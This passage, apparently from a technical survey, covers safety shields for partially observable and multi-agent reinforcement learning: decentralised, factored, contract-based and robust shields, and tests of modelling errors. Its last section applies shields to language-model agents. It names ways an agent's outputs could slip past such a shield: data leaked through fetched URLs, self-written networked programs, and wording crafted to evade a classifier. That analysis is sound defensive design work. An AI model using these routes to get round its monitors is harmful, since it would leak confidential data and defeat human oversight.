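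The results are less encouraging for pursuit-evasion games, which are closer to collision avoidance. The three variants of the 2025 method had errors of 37, 48 and 1 on a 2-by-2 grid over four steps, and 95, 9 and 6 on one 3-by-3 version, where the computed game values lay between −6 and 0. The 2026 comparison does not include these games.

*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) instead keeps one policy for each player. The method repeatedly computes how an opponent would exploit each policy and blends a small correction into it, which concentrates the computation on situations where the current policies are weak. The reported results are competitive over short horizons and often better over long ones. The convergence guarantee assumes exact local updates and sufficient coverage of the possible situations.

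These solvers handle a single objective, but a penalty for failure can combine reward and risk into one. Suppose the total reward is always between 0 and 10, entering the avoid set incurs a penalty of $\lambda=1{,}000$, and the solver finds a policy that guarantees a combined score of at least 6 against every adversary. The expected reward is at most 10, so the expected penalty is at most 4, and the probability of failure is at most $4/1{,}000$, or 0.4%. If the true guarantee is 0.05 lower than the solver's figure, the bound rises only to 0.405%.

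## Several cooperating agents with separate views

So far a single agent has faced the adversary. The protected side is often a team, such as robots in a warehouse or cars at a junction, whose members each have their own sensors and choose their own actions. The usual model is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which agents act at the same time for a shared reward and each receives only its own observations.

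If the members can pool their observations instantly and without errors, the team is in effect a single agent. Its observation is the list of everyone's observations, and its action, called a joint action, is the list of everyone's actions. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) studies such a team, which tracks one joint belief and takes only joint actions that keep that belief within a set the designer considers safe. If the members cannot communicate, they can choose a joint action that is unsafe even though each member's part of it looks harmless, a problem a single agent never has.

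### Two robots at a doorway

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the safe joint actions are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). We can read 1 as entering a narrow doorway and 0 as waiting, so the agents collide only if both enter. Suppose the team earns most from (1,0).

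If each agent keeps only the actions that are safe whatever the other does, the only joint action left is (0,0), where both wait, and neither ever gets through the doorway. If agent 2 commits to waiting, agent 1 can either wait or enter, and the team can earn its best reward.

Agents that cannot communicate don't know each other's current choices, so any combination of their allowed actions can occur. If agent $i$ has the allowed set $R^i$, the whole product of these sets must therefore be safe:

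$$R^1\times R^2\times\dots\times R^n\subseteq\mathrm{Safe}(s).$$

In the doorway example, two products satisfy this and cannot be extended: {0,1}×{0} and {0}×{0,1}. Merging them gives {0,1}×{0,1}, which includes the collision. When safety must be certain, a single agent has one largest permissive policy, but a team may have several that cannot be extended, so someone has to choose one.

Some safety rules leave agents no choice when they must act independently. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) mentions a rule that an even number of agents must pick a particular action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe. But any agent with a choice could make the number odd, so every safe product of individual action sets contains only one joint action.

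### One shield for the team, or one for each area

The simplest solution is a central shield, which receives every agent's proposed action and checks the joint action. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) compute one by treating the team as one player and the environment as its opponent. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

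In one of their examples, a blue robot and an orange robot move along a corridor. When the blue robot is immediately to the left of the orange one, and neither is at the end of the corridor, the outcomes are:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue moves left** | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Blue stays** | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| **Blue moves right** | Collision | Collision | Safe |

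The central shield allows all six safe joint actions, but it needs instant communication with every robot. It also takes more computation as the team grows, since two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Factored shielding instead uses several smaller shields, each responsible for one area. "Factored" here means that the space is divided, not that safety variables are separated from reward variables. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both shields accept the request. Each shield allows for the possibility that a request to leave will fail. The shields still have to communicate with the agents in their area and with one another.

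ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds on four maps, each with two agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. Each factored shield covered a 3-by-3 block of cells. The figures are averages from the evaluation after 1,000 training episodes, and neither kind of shield allowed any collisions:

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
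|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The factored shields reduced reward only slightly on three maps, but on MIT the agents earned about half as much as with the central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that switching between shields can delay the agents.

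Increasing the penalty for collisions did not stop agents that learned independently from colliding. On two maps, to avoid the penalty, they gave up on reaching their targets.

Factored shields made it possible to protect a team of four agents. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agents had no collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded agents had about 207 in the first task and 14,419 in the second. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones.

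### A separate allowed set for each agent

Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method removes the need for agents to communicate by turning a central shield into a separate shield for each agent. Every combination of actions that these shields allow must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did.

Suppose each agent controls a valve, and water sometimes fails to flow even when a valve is open. An agent that sees no flow from another agent's valve can't tell whether that valve is closed. If the shield's next state depended on whether the valve was closed, the agents' copies of the shield could end up in different states.

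For each state of the central shield and each observation, the algorithm builds the product one action at a time:

1. Pick any safe joint action, and allow each agent only its own part of it.
2. Take another action of one agent and list all the joint actions that allowing it would add.
3. Allow the action if all of these are safe and none makes the shield's next state ambiguous.
4. Repeat until every action of every agent has had its turn.

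The result depends on the starting point. In the corridor, starting from "both stay" gives the product in which blue may move left or stay and orange may stay or move right. This keeps four of the six safe joint actions, but the robots cannot both move in the same direction. Starting from "both move right" gives blue all three actions and restricts orange to moving right.

Splitting a central shield into separate shields rules out few additional joint actions when the agents are rarely close together. On a grid where two agents had 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed 23.30 on average over its states, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

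Melcer and colleagues trained agents on the same four maps, with fixed and random starting positions. There were no collisions with either kind of shield, and up to 12.3 in 100 test episodes without one. Average returns with separate shields ranged from about 8 points below those with a central shield to 3 points above. The largest losses were on Pentagon, where the return fell from 89.0 to 82.0 with fixed starts and from 88.4 to 80.3 with random starts.

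In another test, two particles with momentum had to swap places while staying within ten units of each other. When the agents saw only their relative position and started at random, unshielded agents committed 115.7 violations in 100 episodes and scored 33.2. Agents with separate shields had no violations and scored 80.5, compared with 70.8 for agents with the central shield. The separate shields inferred momentum from successive positions, information that the agents' own policies did not use.

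### When the agents see different things

The 2022 method requires that all agents be able to work out the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. It cites earlier proofs that the general problem is undecidable when the agents receive different observations, whereas the single-agent problem is decidable.

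Their method looks only for shields in which each agent's allowed set depends on its current observation, or on a fixed number of recent ones. The designer chooses a safe product for every state. An agent that can't tell several states apart may take only the actions that the chosen products allow it in all of them:

$$D_i(o)=\bigcap_{s\,:\,o\text{ is possible for agent }i\text{ in }s}R^i(s).$$

If none of these sets is empty, the shields are safe. No agent needs to know the state, because the designer fixed the product for each state in advance.

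One bad choice of product can make the whole construction fail. Suppose that two agents must choose the same action in state $s_0$ and opposite actions in state $s_1$, and that only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the product fixes agent 1's action at 0 in both states, agent 2 would have to choose 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_1$, which it cannot do because it cannot tell which state it is in. If the product instead fixes agent 2's action at 0, agent 1 can choose 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_1$, and the team is safe.

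Each state in this example has two possible products, so there are four combinations, and two of them work. With 100 such states, there would be $2^{100}$ combinations. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the choice as a set of constraints on yes-or-no variables and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints. The method always finishes, but it may report failure even when a shield with more memory exists.

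In one test, two agents could see each other only when they were within two cells. Unshielded agents averaged 113.4 violations in 100 episodes, and the new shields prevented all of them. A harder test forced the agents to move at every step, and they could see only adjacent cells. An agent could switch on a flashlight that let both see each other up to five cells away for one step, but the flashlight then needed several steps to recharge. Only the SAT-based method found separate shields for this task. These are some of the average rewards over ten runs:

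| Grid | Recharge steps | Shield without memory | Shield with one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations in 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6×6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10×10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10×10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

On the small grid, staying safe without communication reduces the agents' performance considerably, especially when the flashlight recharges slowly. One step of memory helps because agents that have just seen each other know for a short time which moves are safe.

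On the large grid, the separate shields with memory did better than the central shield, although the central shield allows more. The central shield's averages have standard errors of 14 to 17 points, so the difference is uncertain. To explain similar results in another task, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield may allow an action at one moment and block it at another for reasons the agent can't see, which makes learning harder.

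### Agents that see nothing

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from a global specification written by a designer. It lists the states the team may enter next, and this list can change from step to step. Their program turns the specification into a global shield and then into a local shield for each agent. Each local shield tracks every state of the global shield that fits its agent's observations, much as a single agent tracks its belief support.

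In the motivating example, two blind agents must reach their targets without ever being in the same cell. The specification is a sequence of three safe states, ending with both agents at their targets. Each agent can follow its part by counting steps, so the shield works like a timetable. A model checker confirmed that the probability of a collision was zero.

Yang and Yoshida say that no shield based only on the agents' observations could work here. But their agents are allowed to stay still, so a shield that always keeps both in place would be safe, although the agents would never reach their targets. The timetable lets blind agents move safely, because the step count gives them shared information that their sensors don't provide.

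The larger tests compared a strict shield, which treats all situations alike, with a flexible one that has a separate rule for each combination of observations. The agents moved at random among the allowed actions on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 73% of runs with two agents and 97% of runs with three ended in a collision, while no runs with either shield did.

| Agents | How far they see | Reached targets, strict shield | Reached targets, flexible shield | No allowed action left, flexible shield |
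|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Nothing | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The right-hand column weakens the claim of safety. When the flexible shield allows no action, the run counts as a shield failure rather than a collision, but a real robot would still have to do something. With three agents that see one cell, this happened in 41% of runs. The strict shield always allowed at least one action, usually staying put.

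### Promises between agents

Size is a poor guide to which product is best. In the doorway, {0,1}×{0} and {0}×{0,1} are equally large, but only {0,1}×{0} contains the joint action with the highest reward. Which product is largest also depends on whether one counts joint or individual actions. Suppose one safe product gives the two agents one and five actions, and another gives them two and three. Yang and Yoshida's rule maximises the number of joint actions, so it would pick the second product, which has six joint actions rather than five. Adalat and colleagues' rule first maximises the total number of individual actions, so it would pick the first product, which has six individual actions rather than five.

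Adalat and colleagues therefore use contracts, which let the reward guide the choice. A contract gives each agent an obligation, such as "agent 2 always waits", and together the obligations must imply the team's safety rule. Each agent's shield can then rely on the other agents meeting their obligations.

This could become circular, with each agent's safety resting on promises that are themselves unproven. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids the problem by putting the agents in order, so that each relies only on the guarantees of those before it. Adalat and colleagues check the whole contract at once. Let $x$ be a state of the game together with a record of how each obligation stands, and let $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ be the set of possible next states after joint action $a$. Starting with all the states, they repeatedly apply

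$$T(W)=\{x:\text{no obligation is broken in }x,\ \text{and some non-empty product }R\text{ has }\mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W\text{ for all }a\in R\}$$

until nothing changes. This is the same backward removal that a single agent uses, with products of allowed sets in place of single actions.

A product can contain just one joint action, so a shield that must allow a product of the agents' action sets can still protect every state that a central controller could keep safe. If every agent can work out what the shield allows it, splitting up the shield therefore reduces the agents' freedom of choice but not their safety. In principle it need not reduce reward either, because a team that sees the state has an optimal policy that picks one fixed joint action per state. But a designer who already knew that policy, and could build the shield to allow it, would not need the agents to learn.

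In the Pressure Plate test, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the door-holders might leave at any time, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, so it never reaches the goal. If a contract commits them to stay on their plates until the runner has finished, the shield can let it through.

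Before training, the program lists candidate contracts and keeps those that pass the check. In the largest problems it considered up to 12,001 candidates and kept up to 390. During training, a bandit algorithm picks a contract for each block of episodes, trying the options and increasingly favouring those that have earned higher rewards. Contracts change only between episodes, so every episode is safe.

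Adalat and colleagues tested this on six cooperative tasks, including train scheduling, warehouse delivery and a platoon of cars. On three of the tasks, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. On the others, contracts raised the reward closer to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield.

The method can find the best safe policy only if some contract on the list allows it, and even then the bandit algorithm is not guaranteed to settle on that contract.

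### Outsiders and unreliable teammates

None of these teams faces an adversary in the grid tests, but most of the methods can account for one. The table shows how they do so and what the agents need at run time.

| Method | What the agents need | Can it cover an outside adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | Instant contact with the shield | Yes, as part of the environment that the team plays against |
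| Factored shields | Contact with the shields for their areas | Yes, if the shields' models include it |
| Separate shields, 2022 | The same safety-relevant information | Yes, if they all see what they need to know about it |
| Separate shields, 2024 | Their own observations | Yes, as one cause of uncertain outcomes |
| Local shields from a specification | Their own observations and a memory | Not as published |
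| Contracts | Enough information to work out their own allowed sets | Yes for safety, but not for reward |

The 2024 method handles an outsider easily because it allows a joint action to have several possible outcomes and requires all of them to be safe. Contracts do the same, so the designer can treat the outsider's moves as chance, as with a single agent. The claim about reward would not carry over, because it assumes that those moves have fixed probabilities. Yang and Yoshida's published rule keeps a joint action if it can lead to an approved state. That is enough in their grids, where each joint action has one outcome, but with an outsider the same action could also lead to a collision.

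As with a single agent, what the outsider can see doesn't matter when safety must be certain, because the same argument works once each member's policy is fixed.

The separate shields rely on every teammate obeying its own. If agent 2 has committed to waiting at the doorway but enters because of a fault, agent 1 may enter too and collide with it. If a designer knows that one teammate is unreliable, they can treat it as part of the adversary, but the others can then no longer take actions that are safe only if it cooperates.

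If the designer doesn't know which team member will fail, the safety margin must cover every possible fault. Suppose a doorway has room for $k$ robots at once and up to $f$ robots may ignore their shields. If at least $f$ others are waiting, at most $k-f$ robots can be free to enter. With one possible failure, that means two robots for a doorway that holds three, and none for a doorway that holds one.

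## Testing the guarantee against errors in the model

A teammate that ignores its shield is one of many ways the world can differ from the model behind a safety claim. The claim is a theorem about that model, so even if the theorem is correct, the robot can still crash if the world does something the model leaves out.

### What the model has to get right

The list starts with the errors that usually do the most damage.

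1. The adversary's actions. An opponent can use a move that the model omits as often as it likes, and at the worst moment.
2. The possible transitions. A missing outcome of chance does the same harm, but chance decides when.
3. The avoid set. If it omits a kind of accident, the policy may cause that accident and still satisfy the theorem.
4. The observation of the safety variables. A shield that misreads the state allows the actions that are safe somewhere else.
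5. The probabilities. These matter only for threshold claims.

Including too much is safe for the first two items. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) prove that taking actions away from the adversary never shrinks the winning region. Adding actions therefore never enlarges it, so a designer who is unsure whether the adversary can do something should assume that it can. Cano Córdoba did this with a car in a driving simulator by overestimating its acceleration and underestimating its braking.

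No such rule helps if the avoid set omits an accident because nobody thought of it. Even a known accident is easy to describe wrongly. In one of Cano Córdoba's tests, two cars approach an intersection on different roads, and the state records each car's speed and its distance from the crossing. As printed, the avoid set contains the states in which the two distances are equal. This forbids both cars from being 50 metres away, which is harmless, and permits one car to be on the crossing while the other is 2 metres short of it, which is less than a car's length. His shield prevented collisions in every scenario he tried, so the program may use a different definition, or the cautious driving model may have made up for the error in this one.

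Observation errors are worse when an adversary chooses them. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, study an adversary that knows the true state and chooses which reading the agent receives, within a permitted set. An ordinary POMDP cannot represent this because its observation probabilities are fixed. They convert the problem into a one-sided game in which the adversary's move is to choose the reading, and compute policies that are approximately optimal for reward, not safety.

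A shield that works on belief supports already allows for any possible reading, so an adversary's power to choose the reading matters only for threshold safety, where it can greatly increase the risk. The coin-tossing robot with the noisy sensor had a 5% risk per round. If the vehicle could choose among the readings the sensor can give, it could raise that risk to 50%.

### A vehicle that sometimes jumps

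In the distance game, with its window of 1 to 4 cells, the permissive policy makes the robot end each turn at distance 2 or 3. Suppose the real vehicle behaves as modelled, except that in each round, with probability 0.001, it can jump two cells.

| Robot ends its turn at | Jump inwards | Jump outwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance 0, collision | Distance 4, the robot recovers |
| 3 | Distance 1, the robot recovers | Distance 5, contact lost |

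A vehicle that sees the distance and picks the direction can make every jump fatal. The robot then survives 1,000 rounds with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 0.37, so a policy with a proven risk of zero has an actual risk of about 63%. If each jump goes in a random direction, half of the jumps are fatal and the risk is 39%.

Two policies that are equally safe in the model can differ in safety when the model is wrong. Suppose the vehicle only jumps inwards. A robot that always ends its turn at distance 2 dies at the first jump, so its risk is still 63%. A robot that returns to distance 3 whenever it can survives the first jump, which leaves it at distance 1. From there it can only get back to distance 2, and the vehicle can stop it from getting further away by closing in one cell every turn. The second jump is then fatal, and the probability of at least two jumps in 1,000 rounds is 26%.

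The designer might add the jump to the model and recompute the shield. On its turn, the vehicle can end the game with an ordinary step from distances 1 and 4, and with a jump from distances 2 and 3. The removal procedure therefore deletes all four of the vehicle's states in its first pass and all four of the robot's in its second, leaving the winning region empty.

The value 0.001 does not affect this result, because the procedure checks only whether a transition is possible. A jump with a probability of one in a billion would also empty the region and leave the shield no action to allow, even though a robot following the old policy would then fail within 1,000 rounds only about once in a million missions. Certain safety either holds or does not, so there is no slightly weaker version to fall back on.

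A wider window does not restore certain safety, because the vehicle can now change the distance by more than the robot can. It does reduce the risk. A robot that returns to the middle of the window whenever possible loses at most one cell of margin with each jump:

| Allowed distances | Jumps needed to end the game | Worst-case risk over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 26% |
| 1 to 7 | 3 | 8% |
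| 1 to 9 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 1 to 11 | 5 | 0.4% |

These are threshold claims, so they depend on the figure of 0.001, which somebody has to estimate.

### Shields for a whole set of models

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accounts for errors in such estimates. It works in four steps:

1. Try every action many times in every state of the safety model, using a simulator, and count the outcomes.
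2. Turn each count into an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.
3. Compute the highest probability of failure that any values in these intervals could produce, assuming the agent plays as safely as it can.
4. At run time, keep a record of the remaining risk budget, and allow an action only if the worst-case average of the budgets assigned to the next states is within it.

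The fourth step also lets the agent divide its risk budget. In the earlier example, a robot with a 5% budget passes a light that is equally likely to be green or red, then reaches a shortcut with a 10% risk. The robot can assign 10% to green and nothing to red, which averages 5%. If the samples show only that the probability of green is between 0.4 and 0.6, the risk could be as high as 6%, so the shield blocks this division. The robot could instead assign 8.3% to green and take the shortcut on five out of six green lights.

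The method assumes that the safety model is finite, that the agent can see the model's state, and that a simulator can produce samples for every action. It covers a single agent facing uncertain probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave stochastic games, where a second player also chooses actions, to future work.

They also point out that samples cannot prove a transition impossible. If a tester watches the vehicle for 1,000 rounds and sees no jump, which would happen 37% of the time, the 95% interval for the jump's probability runs from 0 to about 0.37%. At 0.37%, the risk over a mission of 1,000 rounds would be 97.5%. Lowering this upper limit on mission risk to 1% would take about 367,000 rounds without a jump.

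The usual solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, the chance of a possible jump not appearing in 3,700 rounds is below 2.5%. The test in the paper is stricter. It adds the lower ends of the intervals for all outcomes seen so far, and rules out further outcomes once the sum exceeds one minus the minimum. For a vehicle that makes its three ordinary moves equally often, with a 95% interval for each, this takes about 7.7 million rounds. The minimum is still an assumption that cannot be checked from the samples.

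Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions of each of three problems: managing a media buffer, crossing a grid that contains bombs, and Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and set the overall confidence at 95%. In ordinary Pacman, the probability of being caught had to stay below 5%.

A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke its limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields stayed within their limits wherever the program could build them. It could not build them with too few samples, as in a version of Pacman in which moves sometimes slip. As the number of samples increased, the rewards of agents with robust shields approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

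The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Each test used three runs of 15 episodes. If the real risk of capture were 6.4% per episode, all 45 episodes would still pass without a capture about one time in 20.

### Measuring whether a system can be defended

A solved safety game can also show how much must be given up to guarantee safety. Hsain and Almuhammadi use one to judge computer network designs before anyone builds them. Their reference network has a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server, joined by six one-way links. One of these links is a forgotten direct connection from the gateway to the workstation.

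The attacker starts on one machine and can spread along links or destroy machines it has entered, at most twice. The defender can monitor, isolate, restore or repair. It must keep at least three machines running and must never let the database and the backup be compromised or destroyed at the same time.

The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 violate the rules. The removal procedure deletes another 26,270 and leaves a winning region of 23,730 that contains the starting position, so the network is defensible.

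Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the winning region, ten times for each network, and measured the average share of machines that the attacker had not touched. The table compares the reference network with four variants.

| Network | Rule-abiding positions that the defender can hold | Defender's actions that the shield allows | Clean machines under attack |
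|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 47.5% | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 46.6% | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destruction | 41.1% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must run | 67.9% | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| Forgotten link removed | 47.7% | 73.3% | 80.7% |

All five networks are defensible, but the one with many more links keeps 22.7% of its machines clean and the one without the forgotten link keeps 80.7%, although their winning regions differ by only 548 positions. A buyer who asks only whether the system can be kept safe would not learn how many machines stay clean.

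The unlimited-destruction row directly tests the first requirement on the list. The designer gives the adversary an ability it lacked in the original model and solves the game again. In this case the guarantee still holds, but the shield allows far fewer of the defender's actions.

The winning region deserves more trust than the share of clean machines because it covers every attacker with the listed actions. The share of clean machines reflects one learning method, and a better attacker might lower it. Every network in the paper was defensible, including 90 random ones, so the published results include no system that fails.

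The model is deterministic, and both players see everything. Full visibility conflicts with the model's description of the machines, in which one possible status is that the attacker has access and the defender is unaware of it. The shield still uses that status to choose the defender's safe actions. A real defender could not tell such a machine from a clean one until it monitored them, so it might have no certain defence. The size of the game is another limit, since the same construction with ten machines instead of five has about 469 million positions.

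### Four tests for a policy that is said to be safe

The test that takes the least effort is to search for situations in which the shield allows no action. A program starts from every possible initial state, follows every allowed action and every response in the model, and reports any such situation. It should find none for a shield computed from a single winning region, so any report means a programming error. When a shield is combined from several regions or several agents, the search can find gaps in the shield itself.

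The search is more informative if the program runs the old shield in a harsher model. In the distance game, adding the jump exposes a failure within one turn of the vehicle.

The second test uses a deliberately hostile opponent. An opponent that has only the moves in the model can expose bugs in the software but cannot test the model's assumptions, so testers should also give it every physically possible move.

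The attacker also needs time to learn. Hsain and Almuhammadi's attacker with unlimited destruction looked weak early in training. After about 100 episodes, more than 75% of machines were clean, because the attacker used many of its moves to destroy machines, which does not reduce the number of clean ones. By the end of 3,000 episodes, the clean share had fallen to 47.5%.

Third, the operator can log how often the shield intervenes. In a grid world where Cano Córdoba's robot collected treasure while a child chased it, the shield intervened 117 times in 2,000 steps when observations arrived immediately. When they arrived three steps late, it intervened 182 times, and the robot's score fell from 50 to 30. The count partly measures how cautious the shield has to be, so a high number is not in itself a sign of danger. A rate far from the one in simulation should worry an operator. A shield that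 never intervenes may be disconnected or have an empty avoid set, like the one in the drone's printed formula.

The last test continues for as long as the system runs. After every turn, a monitor checks whether the change in the safety variables matches a transition in the model, and raises an alarm if it does not. In the distance game, for example, a jump from 2 to 4 is harmless but shows that the model is wrong.

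How much this helps depends on the margin. With distances 1 to 4 and jumps in random directions, half of all first jumps are fatal, so abandoning the mission at the first alarm reduces the risk over 1,000 rounds only from 39% to 32%. With distances 1 to 5, a robot that rests in the middle always survives the first jump. It is then in danger only while it leaves, with a risk of 0.1% per round.

When the agent sees only noisy readings, the monitor checks whether any state still fits the observations. If none does, the belief support is empty, which proves the model has an error, but noise can hide an error. For example, if the vehicle jumps from 3 to 1 and the sensor can be off by one cell, the reading is 0, 1 or 2, and only 0 is impossible under the model.

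| Error in the model | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Missing adversary action | A hostile opponent with full physical abilities causes a failure, or the monitor sees an impossible step |
| Missing transition | The monitor sees an impossible step, perhaps only after very many rounds |
| Wrong avoid set | Accidents happen while the log reports that all is well, or the shield blocks harmless actions |
| Misread safety variables | A second sensor disagrees with the first, or no state fits the observations |
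| Wrong probabilities | Over a long log, outcomes occur more or less often than their intervals allow |

An avoid set that is too small is the hardest of these errors to find by machine, because every automatic check uses the same faulty definition of what is unsafe. People have to review what the system did and judge for themselves whether it was safe.

### Agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model reads files, messages and web pages, and acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email. Nobody can list the states of that environment, and outsiders can put any text into it. To apply these methods, a designer would need a small set of safety variables that is readable, closed and observed, which are the three conditions for splitting the state.

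The rest of the environment can stay outside the safety model. In the Pacman experiments, the coins alone have up to $2^{28}$ arrangements, but the shield leaves them out and uses 4,624 states. The language model can also remain a black box, like any learning algorithm used with a shield.

Suppose the rule is that confidential data must not leave a company. A shield between the agent and its tools could keep one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the agent has opened a confidential file. Once it has, the shield blocks every tool that can send data outside. Solving this game is trivial, and the guarantee rests entirely on the modelling:

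- The list of tools that can send data must be complete. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can itself carry data to the owner of the site. A model that treats fetching as harmless repeats the error of the missing jump.
- Every action must pass through the shield. If the agent can write and run a program with its own network connection, the list of tools no longer describes what it can do.
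- The labels on files must be reliable. If a second language model decides what is confidential and misses 1% of cases, the designer can make only a threshold claim. An outsider who writes some of the text can also search for wording that the classifier misses, so the 1% is not a fixed probability.
- The variables must be able to express the bad outcome. Whether a message misleads a customer depends on its meaning, and no short list of yes-or-no variables settles that.

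The rule could also make the agent much less useful, since it could not email a customer for the rest of the session after opening one confidential file. A designer could let a person approve individual messages, but the guarantee would then depend on that person's judgement too.

Testing has the same limits here as it did for the vehicle. If 1,000 hostile documents cause no leak, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate still extends to 0.37%. That interval applies only to documents sampled the same way, and an attacker can write a different kind.
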